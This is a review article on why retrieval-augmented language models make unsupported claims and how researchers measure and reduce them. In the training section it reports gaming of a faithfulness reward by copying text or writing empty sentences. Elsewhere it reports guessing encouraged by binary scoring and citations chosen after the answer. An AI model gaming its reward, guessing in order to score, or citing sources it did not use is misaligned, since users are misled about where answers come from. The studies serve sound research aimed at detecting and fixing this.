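*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu et al., 2024) distinguished random passages from distracting ones, which are related to the question but don't answer it. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) reports that the earlier paper found distracting passages made answers worse, but random ones did not. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark, cites *The Power of Noise* as evidence that some off-topic documents can help.

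Amiraz and colleagues measure how distracting a passage is. They show a model one irrelevant passage p with a question q, tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer, and calculate

DE(p) = 1 − P( NO-RESPONSE | q, p )

A score near 1 means the model will almost certainly try to answer. Scores for the same passage were similar across models, so the effect depends largely on the passage.

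The researchers then put one irrelevant passage next to the right one. With the right passage alone, seven open models answered 79% to 84% of questions correctly. Adding a passage that scored below 0.2 reduced accuracy by up to about five points, and adding one that scored above 0.8 reduced it by 6 to 11 points. Even the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, lost 6 points.

In one experiment, Falcon-3-3B was asked which film featured the song "On the Road Again". It received a passage with the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, and a distracting passage, written by another model for the experiment, which said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, repeating the title from the distracting passage but missing that the passage called this belief wrong. The answer contradicts both passages,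 but a reader who searched them for the title would find it.

Better search tools can make this problem worse. When Amiraz and colleagues added a second model to reorder the results, the irrelevant passages that remained near the top were more distracting, because both ranking systems had wrongly ranked them highly. Thakur and colleagues found that all 12 models they tested correctly abstained less often when queries were rewritten and results reordered. These steps also bring more of the right passages to the top, so they may still be worth using when the collection contains the answer.

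Several good passages offer some protection against bad ones. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models answered from five passages. Replacing two good passages with similar ones that lacked the answer lowered accuracy only from 56.9% to 54.9%, because three good ones remained.

### Where the key passage stands

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made the order of passages a well-known concern. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), the researchers varied the position of the document containing the answer among other documents. Accuracy was highest when that document was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to contexts of 128,000 tokens, but found that models generally favoured text near the end and had trouble with both the middle and the earlier parts.

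A passage's position seems to matter much less with ordinary search results. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten results for more than 60% of queries. A bad position weakens the influence of a distracting passage as well as that of the right one, so the two effects largely cancel out. Arranging passages to suit a model's positional preferences worked no better than shuffling them.

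Training has also reduced the problem in one model, which became better at recovering facts from the middle of long inputs as it trained on more long texts (*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, 2026). But newer models can still have this problem. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either in the middle of other material or at the end. They used 50 problems for each combination of position, length and surrounding text. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

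| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Among unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −36 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −32 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −56 |

Three of the four models had little trouble when solved problems surrounded the target problem, even in a long context. All four did badly in a much shorter context full of unsolved problems. Some of these errors may have come from confusion about which problem to solve, because accuracy returned almost to normal when the researchers repeated the target at the end. In a RAG system the question usually stands apart from the documents, so the test is a poor measure of how often a model will overlook a retrieved passage. The results still suggest that the kind of text around the key material matters more than the length of the context.

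### Documents that are out of date or disagree

An old collection does little harm if the facts haven't changed. Xie and colleagues gave six models a copy of Wikipedia from 2018 instead of one from 2025, and average accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%, presumably because most of the questions concerned settled facts. In Lewis and colleagues' test of world leaders, where the facts had changed, a copy from the wrong year made most answers wrong. Checking whether the retrieved text supports an answer would not catch such errors.

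In one condition, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested the effect of an error in a single document. It replaced the correct answer in a good passage with a plausible wrong one and added four passages that had no answer. Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was unreliable did not work. Nothing else in the context contradicted the altered passage, so a model could only have detected the error from what it had learned in training.

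When retrieved documents contradict one another, the context at least contains evidence of a problem. Filtering the documents can remove that evidence, and a system given only one side of a dispute will report that side as fact. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports that a standard RAG system correctly answered 49.2% of the questions in ConflictQA, a set with naturally occurring conflicts. Self-RAG, which filters the retrieved passages, did slightly worse, at 47.8%. According to the paper, the filter probably removed too much of the contradictory evidence.

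*ConflictRAG* proposes a method that checks for conflicts between documents before answering. On a constructed set of conflicting documents, it scored 88.7% for detecting conflicts, compared with 58.6% for the alternative. (The score combines the share of conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that were real.) But the share of correct answers rose by only 6.1 percentage points, and at least two of those points may reflect the grader's preference for the method's neatly structured output. Detecting a contradiction also doesn't establish which document is right. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), which tested models as checkers of retrieved text, leaves that problem to future work and suggests using dates and source credibility.

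When retrieved sources contradict each other, the best answer is often to report the disagreement. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for company documents, gives credit for recognising a conflict only if the answer explicitly points it out. A reply that there is "insufficient information" rightly fails, because it doesn't tell the reader that two sources disagree.

### What happens when the system searches again

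A second search can find what the first one missed. Xie and colleagues raised the maximum number of search rounds for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first search, peaked at about seven rounds and then levelled off. Over the same range, the model became steadily less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions.

Thakur and colleagues found less benefit and more harm. Their models could request up to two more searches if they rated the first results inadequate. Average accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.3%, while correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further searching it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The extra searches lengthened the context. Correct abstention also fell for the models tested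 with ten passages instead of five in a single search, so some of the decline may come from having more text rather than from repeated searching.

Training can add to the problem. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, explain that developers commonly train search agents with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If an answer has probability p of being right, then

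expected reward for answering = p

expected reward for abstaining = 0

so a guess is worthwhile whenever p is above zero. A small model trained in this way abstained on about 1% of questions, and 44% of its answers were wrong. *SAAS* (2026) shows that rewarding only the final answer also affects how much agents search. During training, the share of questions answered without a search dropped almost to zero, while redundant searches kept increasing.

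Repeated searching also lets an early error affect later steps. In Mishra and colleagues' formal model, an agent stores each conclusion without checking whether it is supported, and its later search queries depend on what it has stored. If an agent working on the Harrow Bridge reports noted early that overloaded lorries had caused the crack, its next query might be about lorry weights on the bridge. It could easily find a page on weight limits that seems to confirm the note but contains no evidence for it.

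Direct measurements of this effect are scarce. Xie and colleagues describe a "snowball" in conversations of up to nine turns, but it concerns the model's tendency to answer or abstain, not false claims. GPT-4o-mini was less likely to abstain from an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, while after a series of unanswerable ones it abstained about as often as before, or slightly more.

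Hirsch and colleagues' study of research agents provides a better, though indirect, measure. Most sentences in AI-Q's search summaries contained an error, but only about 15% of the errors in its final reports came from earlier stages. Most early errors seem to have disappeared before the final report, perhaps because the later agents never used those sentences. Most of AI-Q's errors were faulty citations, so this is only a rough guide to how far unsupported claims carry over from one stage to the next.

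## Why does a model go beyond text that answers the question?

A model can depart from its documents even when the search has worked and the right passage is in the context, because the passage is only one influence on each word of the answer and cannot rule any word out. To choose the next word, the model gives every word w in its vocabulary a score s(w) and turns the scores into probabilities:

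p(w) = exp( s(w) ) / Σ exp( s(v) )

where the sum runs over all words v. Each score is roughly a sum of contributions from two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information forward from earlier text, including the retrieved passages. Feed-forward layers transform the result, and their parameters appear to hold much of what the model learned in training.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. Without documents it answered 20 mg, while a medical reference page gave 30 mg. In an illustration with invented numbers, the attention heads add 4 points to the score of "30" and the feed-forward layers add 2 points to the score of "20". The odds in favour of "30" are then exp(4 − 2), or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88% if no other word is in contention. If the heads added only 2 points, the two answers would be equally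 likely.

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make the actual next word of a text more probable, which does not teach the model to prefer the context over its memory. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Faithfulness-QA* that this training treats every word alike, whether the model could have taken it from the context or from memory.

### When the document and the training disagree

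If a document agrees with what a model learned in training, researchers cannot tell from the answer which of the two the model used. They therefore create a disagreement between the two, called a knowledge conflict, usually by changing a fact in the document.

ClashEval has 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, news and Olympic records. The researchers first asked each question without a document, then with the relevant page, and then with altered versions of the page. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10. They changed names to varying degrees, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". The table covers the cases in which either the document or the model's first answer was right, but not both.

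| Model | False document: follows it | False document: keeps its right answer | True document: follows it | True document: keeps its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% | 7% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 21% | 79% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% | 6% |

These models date from 2024, and all of them followed a false document far more often than they ignored a true one. The remaining answers matched neither the document nor the model's first answer. When the document was true, five of the six models gave such answers more often than they repeated their earlier mistake. Llama-3 gave them in 17% of cases and repeated its mistake in 4%. Stored knowledge is therefore only part of the reason models depart from a correct document.

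Whether following a false document is an error depends on what the system is for. ClashEval counts it as an error because the answer is wrong, but FaithEval, a 2025 benchmark, rewards it in one group of questions. According to *aiXamine* (2025), FaithEval contains 4,992 questions in three groups. The expected reply is "unknown" when the context lacks the answer, "conflict" when the context contradicts itself, and whatever the altered text states when it contradicts common knowledge. A model that repeats a false dose from a document would therefore fail ClashEval but pass FaithEval's third group. FaithEval's rule is better for summarizing what a set of documents contains, because a model that silently corrects a document makes an unsupported claim, even when the correction is true.

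*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports FaithEval results for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With the full context, the models gave exactly the expected answer to between 24% and 53% of the questions. Some of the failures were probably harmless differences in wording, because a more lenient score based on overlapping words ranged from 56 to 69 out of 100.

Models are less likely to follow a false document when it is further from the answer they would have given without it. When the olanzapine page gave 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45. When the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20, as it had without the page. Models are also less likely to follow the document when they are more confident in their own answer. In ClashEval, each rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of a model's own answer lowered the share of replies that followed the document by 1 to 4.5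 points, depending on the model and subject.

Differences in plausibility help explain why earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In one, researchers swapped names in a passage, and models kept to their training in 47% of cases. In the other, models were given fluent text that contradicted their training, and they followed the text in 96% of cases. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the false evidence.

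Swapping names is much easier than writing convincing false documents, and Ju and colleagues used it to build 99,094 altered examples. Their software finds the name, date or number that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to someone called Kiyomori. Another places David Soul's birth in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. A model that rejects such a passage may be reacting to its absurdity, so a test like this could overstate how often models ignore ordinary documents.

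Ju and colleagues have not yet tested any model on the collection, and one example in their paper suggests that the collection needs checking. The question is which island group uses the rufiyaa, and the expected answer is Sri Lanka, but the supposedly altered passage still reads "Maldives". This may be only a slip in the paper, but if the data contain the same error, the test would mark a model as unfaithful for reading the passage correctly. An automatic check of 200 examples found no leftover names, but all 200 came from the other half of the collection.

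Newer models still differ in whether they favour the document or their training. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) finds that GPT and Claude models keep to their training most often, while Gemini behaves more like open models. Gemini and the two open models also noted conflicts much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Many interfaces hide the reasoning, so the user may not learn that the document and the model's training disagreed. Although GPT models keep to their training more often than Gemini and the open models, recent ones can still follow a plausible falsehood. *Three Regimes* cites another study in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible context contradicted that knowledge.

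The kind of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarises work in which documents were least likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed. Whether a fact was of this kind was a better predictor than how well known the subject was. This is awkward for RAG, because changing facts are a main reason for retrieving documents.

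### Why reducing one error can increase the other

A model can repeat a false document, or it can override a true one with what it learned in training. If the only change is to make the model rely more on its documents, it will make the second error less often and the first more often. Making it rely less on them will have the opposite effect.

Wu and colleagues tried such an adjustment. They generated one answer with the document and one without it, compared each answer's probability relative to the model's usual range, and kept the answer that ranked higher. The next table shows the rate of each error before and after the adjustment. These rates are twice the published ones to match the earlier table, because the paper divides both errors by the total number of conflicts.

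| Model | Follows a false document | Keeps a wrong answer despite a true document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 21% | 4% → 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% → 22% | 6% → 29% |
| Llama-3 | 53% → 22% | 4% → 38% |

Overall accuracy rose for all three models, from 61.5% to 75.4% in GPT-4o's case. But ClashEval deliberately contains many false documents. Let f be the share of conflicts in which the document is the one at fault. Counting only these two errors, the adjustment helps GPT-4o when

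f × (61 − 21) > (1 − f) × (17 − 4)

which means that f must be above about 25%. For Llama-3 the threshold is about 52%. In a well-kept collection, where the document is usually right and the model usually wrong, the adjustment would do more harm than good.

Adding documents had a similar effect. When the researchers put four related documents next to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the false document in 38% of cases, down from 58% in the matching run with one document. It also followed a true document slightly less often, in 87% of cases instead of 90%. Claude Opus had a larger drop, from 90% to 78%, mostly because it gave more answers that matched neither source.

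### What researchers found inside the models

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that produce these departures. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model, using answers from RAGTruth in which people had marked the unsupported text. They computed two scores for each word of an answer:

context score = similarity( the context words a head attends to most, the word being written )

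memory score = difference( word probabilities before a feed-forward layer, word probabilities after it )

Hallucinated answers, meaning those with statements that the context contradicts or does not support, had lower context scores for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The heads with the clearest differences tended to be "copying heads", which reproduce words from earlier in the text, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). Hallucinated answers also had higher memory scores in the later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the copying heads usually find the right text, but that the model loses the information as it writes and the later layers add too much from training.

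The findings so far are correlations. The researchers then changed the model directly by adding noise to the copying heads and amplifying the later layers. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. This is causal evidence that these parts matter for writing a truthful answer, but it does not measure how many hallucinations they cause. In another experiment, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the later layers whenever the scores suggested an error. GPT-4o, the only judge, rated the resulting output as better.

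Hallucination involves more than memory overpowering the document. When Llama-2 had already learned the right answer, its copying heads used the context better and its later layers added less than in hallucinated answers. Much of what those layers added to hallucinated answers may have been guesswork rather than firm knowledge that contradicted the document. The memory score also registers any change a layer makes to the prediction, whether or not the change comes from a stored fact.

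The parts of a model do not have fixed roles either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by other researchers in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory could switch roles after a slight change in how strongly context and memory conflicted. Adjusting a single head may therefore not steer a model reliably. *MemoReason* (2026) cites an experiment on another part of the model, "entropy neurons", which help to suppress copying from the context. Disabling these neurons changed how models behaved when the context conflicted with their training.

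*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a program that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, so that people can interpret many of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, one feature became active at unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" in an answer about someone whose age the context never mentioned. Another was active when the answer used a prominent word from the source.

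Their detector, RAGLens, combines such features to predict whether an answer contains unsupported text. On two collections of answers by the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty answer gets a higher warning score than a sound one, was between 0.84 and 0.90. In another test, the researchers asked Llama-2-7B to judge answers, and it scored 0.48, which is no better than guessing. A detector that read the same model's features scored 0.88. The model's internal activity thus contained information about whether answers were supported that its written judgements did not reflect.

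RAGLens shows that the features accompany errors, but not that they cause them, because the main experiments did not switch features on or off. A detector trained on a different collection scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth, so some of the signals it relied on were specific to one kind of text. Xiong and colleagues gave the warnings to Llama-2-7B as text and asked it to revise its answers. Human annotators found hallucinations in 32 of the 45 original answers and in 25 of the answers revised after the most detailed warnings. The warnings changed the output, but warnings from another source might have done the same.

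*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* introduces ProbeRAG, which uses a probe, a small classifier trained to judge from a model's internal state whether a statement agrees with what the model has learned. The probe detects knowledge conflicts, not errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was right 97% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on and 82% to 88% of the time on three other benchmarks. The researchers then trained the model to pay more attention to the statements the probe had flagged.

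This changed the output. The model's word-overlap score on FaithEval was 74.4 with the full method, 61.7 without the probe, and 60.3 with a probe that guessed at random, so the gain depended on flagging the right statements. But a model can attend to a passage and still use it badly. As the researchers increased the weight on attention in training, attention to the flagged text kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell.

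The answer's earlier words also draw the model away from the document. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced how much each fragment of an answer depended on the text before it. Unsupported fragments depended more on what the model had already written and less on the supplied context. In their account, the model produces a fact as though it were a connecting phrase, which needs only to follow smoothly from the previous words. They again used the tracing to detect errors, so it does not show that reducing this dependence would prevent them.

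All four studies used small open models, because such work needs access to a model's parameters. It is unknown whether the same mechanisms account for errors in the largest commercial models.

### Does scoring reward unsupported claims?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain false statements by how developers train and score models, and not by particular components. Their argument has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors, and they prove that, roughly,

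rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in telling valid statements from errors

A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned it cannot tell the right date from the other 364. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

The second part explains why later training does not remove the problem. Most tests have the same flaw as the usual reward for search agents: a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

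p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Much of this applies less once the document is in the context. If the page gives a birthday, the model can check a date against it, so the birthday is no longer an arbitrary fact. The model also has less incentive to guess, since the answer most likely to earn the point is normally the one in the document. Kalai and colleagues say their argument covers RAG, but they describe a case where the search fails to produce a confident answer. Their argument therefore explains why a model guesses from insufficient context much better than it explains why a model contradicts a clear passage.

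Scoring incentives do not explain every error. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contained all the information needed. Language models read text in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes counting letters hard for them. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, answered correctly. Some misreadings of documents may likewise come from limited ability, which a change in scoring would not fix.

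The incentive argument is more convincing for details that nobody asked for. Suppose that a grader checks only when Harrow Bridge closed. An answer that adds an invented cause for the crack gets the same mark as one that does not. If graders also like fuller answers, the addition may even pay. Let g be the points gained for the extra detail, c the points lost if the grader finds that it is unsupported, and k the chance of that happening. Adding the detail raises the expected score whenever

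g > k × c

and a grader that never compares the answer with the documents has a k of zero. Oumi's finding that about half of Google's AI Overviews were correct but contained an unsupported claim is what one would expect under such scoring, though it does not prove that scoring was the cause. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under their proposed rule, so the size of the effect is unknown even for questions without documents.

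### Citations chosen after the answer

Wallat and colleagues study post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from its training and then cites a document that agrees. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement.

The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to write cited answers. The model received a question and five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and ran the question again. The phrase alone gave no information about penguins, so a citation to the altered passage would suggest that the model was matching words rather than crediting the source of its answer.

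| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |
| Chosen at random | 12% |

The paper's abstract gives the result as up to 57% of citations, but that figure applies only to phrases planted in one kind of passage and doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations came after the fact. The rate was low for random passages, which shows that the model was not merely matching words. The passage usually had to be on a related subject as well.

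The experiment is suggestive, but it does not directly show where an answer came from. The model might have taken the phrase from the original passage and cited the wrong passage, which would be a citation error rather than an answer from training. Wallat and colleagues also assume that inserting the phrase did not change how the model produced its answer, and they acknowledge that checking this would require looking inside the model. They call their evidence limited because it covers one model and one set of questions.

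A better test of whether a document caused a claim is to change the relevant fact and see whether the claim changes. Wallat and colleagues propose this test but did not run it. ClashEval ran a similar one, although its answers had no citations. GPT-4o kept its correct answer in about a third of the cases where the researchers had altered the document. If they had not altered it, the same answers would have matched the document and a citation to it would have been correct, even though the model could evidently answer without it. Some of the alterations were absurd, so the model may have relied on the original document and rejected only the altered one.

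Checking a citation against its source can show that the source supports the claim, which is what most readers need. But the model may have drawn the claim from its training instead, in which case its answer could stay the same when the source changes. For example, a system may have cited last year's dosage guideline correctly hundreds of times, yet could keep giving the old dose after the guideline is revised. The developer can test for this in advance by altering the guideline and asking again, which a reader who has only the finished answer can't do.

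## What reduces unsupported claims, and can software catch the rest?

A model cannot use a passage that the search did not find, so developers often start by improving the search. They can also change the model's instructions, have software copy quotations into the answer, make the system decline to answer more often, or retrain the model. Each of these has helped in some tests, but unsupported claims remain, so a person or software still has to check the finished answer.

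### Better search and ranking

Adding a retriever can greatly reduce how much a model invents. *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) tested models that write workflows in a machine-readable format. Without a retriever, they invented as many as 21% of the steps or tables. With one, they invented fewer than 7.5% of the steps and 4.5% of the tables. The task suits retrieval unusually well, because the model mostly has to copy the right names from the search results.

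Developers can also split documents into overlapping passages. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* describes a collection of ten-sentence passages in which a new passage starts every five sentences. Any six consecutive sentences therefore appear together in at least one passage, so at least one passage contains both a rule and an exception in the next sentence. This overlap roughly doubles the number of passages to store and search.

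Re-ranking compares the question with the candidate passages more closely than the first search did. It takes a lot of computing. For the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues ran a model with 32 billion parameters over 1,000 candidates for each question. Re-ranking brings more of the right passages to the top, but Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant ones that remain tend to be more misleading. In Thakur and colleagues' test, re-ranking also came with fewer correct abstentions.

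Better search can only prevent errors that the search causes. In the Stanford legal test, even a perfect search would not have prevented most of Westlaw's errors.

### Instructions to keep to the sources

An instruction takes minutes to write and costs almost nothing to run. *VeriCite* (2025) gives a typical one, which tells the model to answer from numbered passages, ignore irrelevant information and "cite at least one passage in each sentence".

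The largest measured effect comes from Mohammadi's pilot study, where instructing the models to keep to the text removed nearly all the unsupported claims. But the original instructions there had not told them to do so. Errors persist even with a strict instruction. Every FACTS Grounding prompt contains one, and the best model still failed about a quarter of the prompts.

Requiring a citation for every sentence may also do some harm. If the model adds a sentence from its training, it must still cite a passage, which would turn an uncited claim into a misattributed one. *VeriCite* has a further step in which the model reads one passage at a time and decides whether it helps answer the question. This can remove irrelevant passages, but a helpful passage may still not support a particular sentence.

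### Quotations that software inserts

A model can change the words of a source when it writes a quotation. To prevent this, a developer can have the model output only the location of a sentence, such as "Report A, sentence 2", and have ordinary software copy that sentence into the answer, so the quotation is exact. A simpler method is to let the model write the quotation and have software search the source for the exact wording. Either method would have stopped the false quotations in the *Farris* briefs, provided the court decisions were in the collection.

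Direct measurements of software-inserted quotations are scarce, but *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences that models had largely copied with sentences they had composed. According to the human labels in RAGTruth, 12.2% of composed sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Part of this gap may arise because models copy when the answer is easy to find. The copied sentences could also contain some of the model's own words, which software-inserted quotations would not.

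The text around a quotation is still generated. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) notes that earlier systems often quoted names or sentence fragments, which are too short to contain a full claim. It therefore requires each quotation to entail the sentence it accompanies. Exact words can also mislead out of context, like the phrase Westlaw's tool took from the *Bragg* opinion. Quotations also make answers less fluent and sometimes less useful, as with Bing Chat's copied statements about biological evolution.

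### Declining when the text is insufficient

Before it shows an answer, a system can test whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question. Joren and colleagues combine a small model's judgement of whether the text is sufficient with the answering model's own confidence. The developer then sets a cut-off for answering. A stricter cut-off raises the share of answers that are right but lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer.

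Combining the sufficiency signal with confidence generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and coverage than confidence alone, though in some cases the signal added nothing. To fit long contexts into the small model, the researchers split them into pieces of 1,600 tokens and called the whole context sufficient if any piece was. This could limit the method, because a question that needs one fact from each of two pieces could look unanswerable.

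In the hand-labelled set, a perfect test for sufficient context would have blocked 21 wrong answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro and five right ones. It would block many more right answers on the larger benchmarks, where models were right much more often without sufficient context. Losing those answers matters to a reader who wants a quick answer, but not to one who needs every claim to rest on a document, because none of those answers did.

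### Training a model to keep to its documents

The obvious way to train for faithfulness is to reward it. The model writes several answers to a question, an automated checker counts the supported sentences in each, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Pham and colleagues show why this often fails. Let ρ be the share of sentences that the model copies, and let a and c be the shares of composed and copied sentences that pass the checker. Then

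reward = a + ρ × (c − a)

Suppose 80% of composed sentences pass and 95% of copied ones do. The average reward is then 0.80 for an answer with no copying, 0.875 for one that is half copied, and 0.95 for one that is all copied. The model can raise its reward by copying more, without getting any better at writing supported sentences.

The next table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures whether the answer contains the expected facts.

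| Training | Sentences supported | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for supported sentences | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Same reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Same reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

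The plain reward produced 14-word answers that were almost perfectly supported, and many of the answers were mostly copied. The penalty for copying made the model decline nearly two-thirds of the questions. All three would have counted as improvements if judged only by the share of supported sentences.

Pham and colleagues propose giving credit to a sentence only if the model composed it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. They also compare each sentence with all the others written for that question. The usual method gives every sentence in an answer the same score, so a copied or empty sentence gets credit for what the other sentences did well. In one example, a three-sentence answer earned full marks although one sentence was copied and another was empty. The usual method reinforced all three sentences, while the new one reinforced only the sentence that earned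 credit.

They tested four small models on five collections of questions. The share of composed sentences without support fell by a median of 38%, as measured by a model not used in training, and human annotators confirmed the drop. A cut of that size would reduce a 20% share, for example, to about 12%. The number of supported composed sentences per answer rose by 46%. Two language models that compared whole answers rated the new ones about as good as the originals.

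In October 2026, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, took the reward from inside the model instead. They relied on earlier evidence that the strength of some attention heads' output differs between true and false answers. A small classifier, the critic, learned to estimate the risk H of a false answer from these strengths, and training then used

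reward = overlap with the reference answer − 0.08 × H

The same reward trained the three parts of the system that rewrite the question, choose the passages and write the answer. On questions from RAGTruth, 21% of answers from Qwen3-8B contained an unsupported claim, compared with 32% for the best rival method. The difference was smaller for Llama3-8B (25% compared with 30%) and Llama2-13B (28% compared with 31%). The critic uses numbers the model has already computed, so training doesn't need a separate judge for every answer.

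The critic is unreliable, though. It was trained on TruthfulQA, a set of true and false answers to general questions, and it ranked a true answer above a false one about 76% of the time. It was also trained to detect falsehood, not lack of support. In one example, the question was why a grand duke's wife had died, and none of the selected passages gave a cause. The model answered "not mentioned", as a faithful system should, and the critic penalised the answer.

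It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the critic. The system did worse when Jia and colleagues removed the critic or shuffled its scores among the answers, but they measured this by overlap with reference answers, not by counting unsupported claims. GPT-4o-mini graded the main results, and a second model gave similar rates for the two systems it checked.

Another possibility is to train models on altered documents, such as those Ju and colleagues built. If this works, the model will follow its documents even when they are false.

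### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most checkers that run after the answer is written split it into claims, look for the passage most relevant to each, and judge whether that passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

Yu and colleagues illustrate their method, RT4CHART, with the answer about a free software trial. One of its five claims is that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension of the trial. The retrieved text has four sentences, which in substance are:

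1. The extension is available only on the free-trial plan.
2. Only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity.
3. The trial lasts 14 days.
4. Users who qualify may ask for one extension of seven days.

A language model first compares the claim with short, overlapping windows of text, here two sentences each. It then reads the whole text.

| Text examined | What it establishes | Verdict |
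|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1 and 2 | Which plan and which users, but not how long | Silent |
| Sentences 2 and 3 | Which users, and the length of the trial itself | Silent |
| Sentences 3 and 4 | How long, but not who qualifies | Silent |
| All four | Plan, users and length | Supported by sentences 1, 2 and 4 |

A checker that stopped after the windows would have raised a false alarm. Another claim, that the trial includes priority email support, is labeled baseless because the result is "silent" at every step. If any window contradicts a claim, the method treats the claim as contradicted unless the full text resolves the contradiction. It flags the whole answer if even one claim is contradicted or baseless.

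In practice the windows are 25 sentences long. Checking 2,675 answers with GPT-4o mini as the judge cost $27.93, or about one cent each. On RAGTruth++, RT4CHART found 72% of the answers that people marked as faulty, and 85% of its flags were right. Vectara's detector raised no false alarms but found only 27%. On the larger set that Yu and colleagues marked themselves, RT4CHART found 92%, and 78% of its flags were right. A language model helped choose which answers in that set to re-mark, and this may favour RT4CHART because it also uses one.

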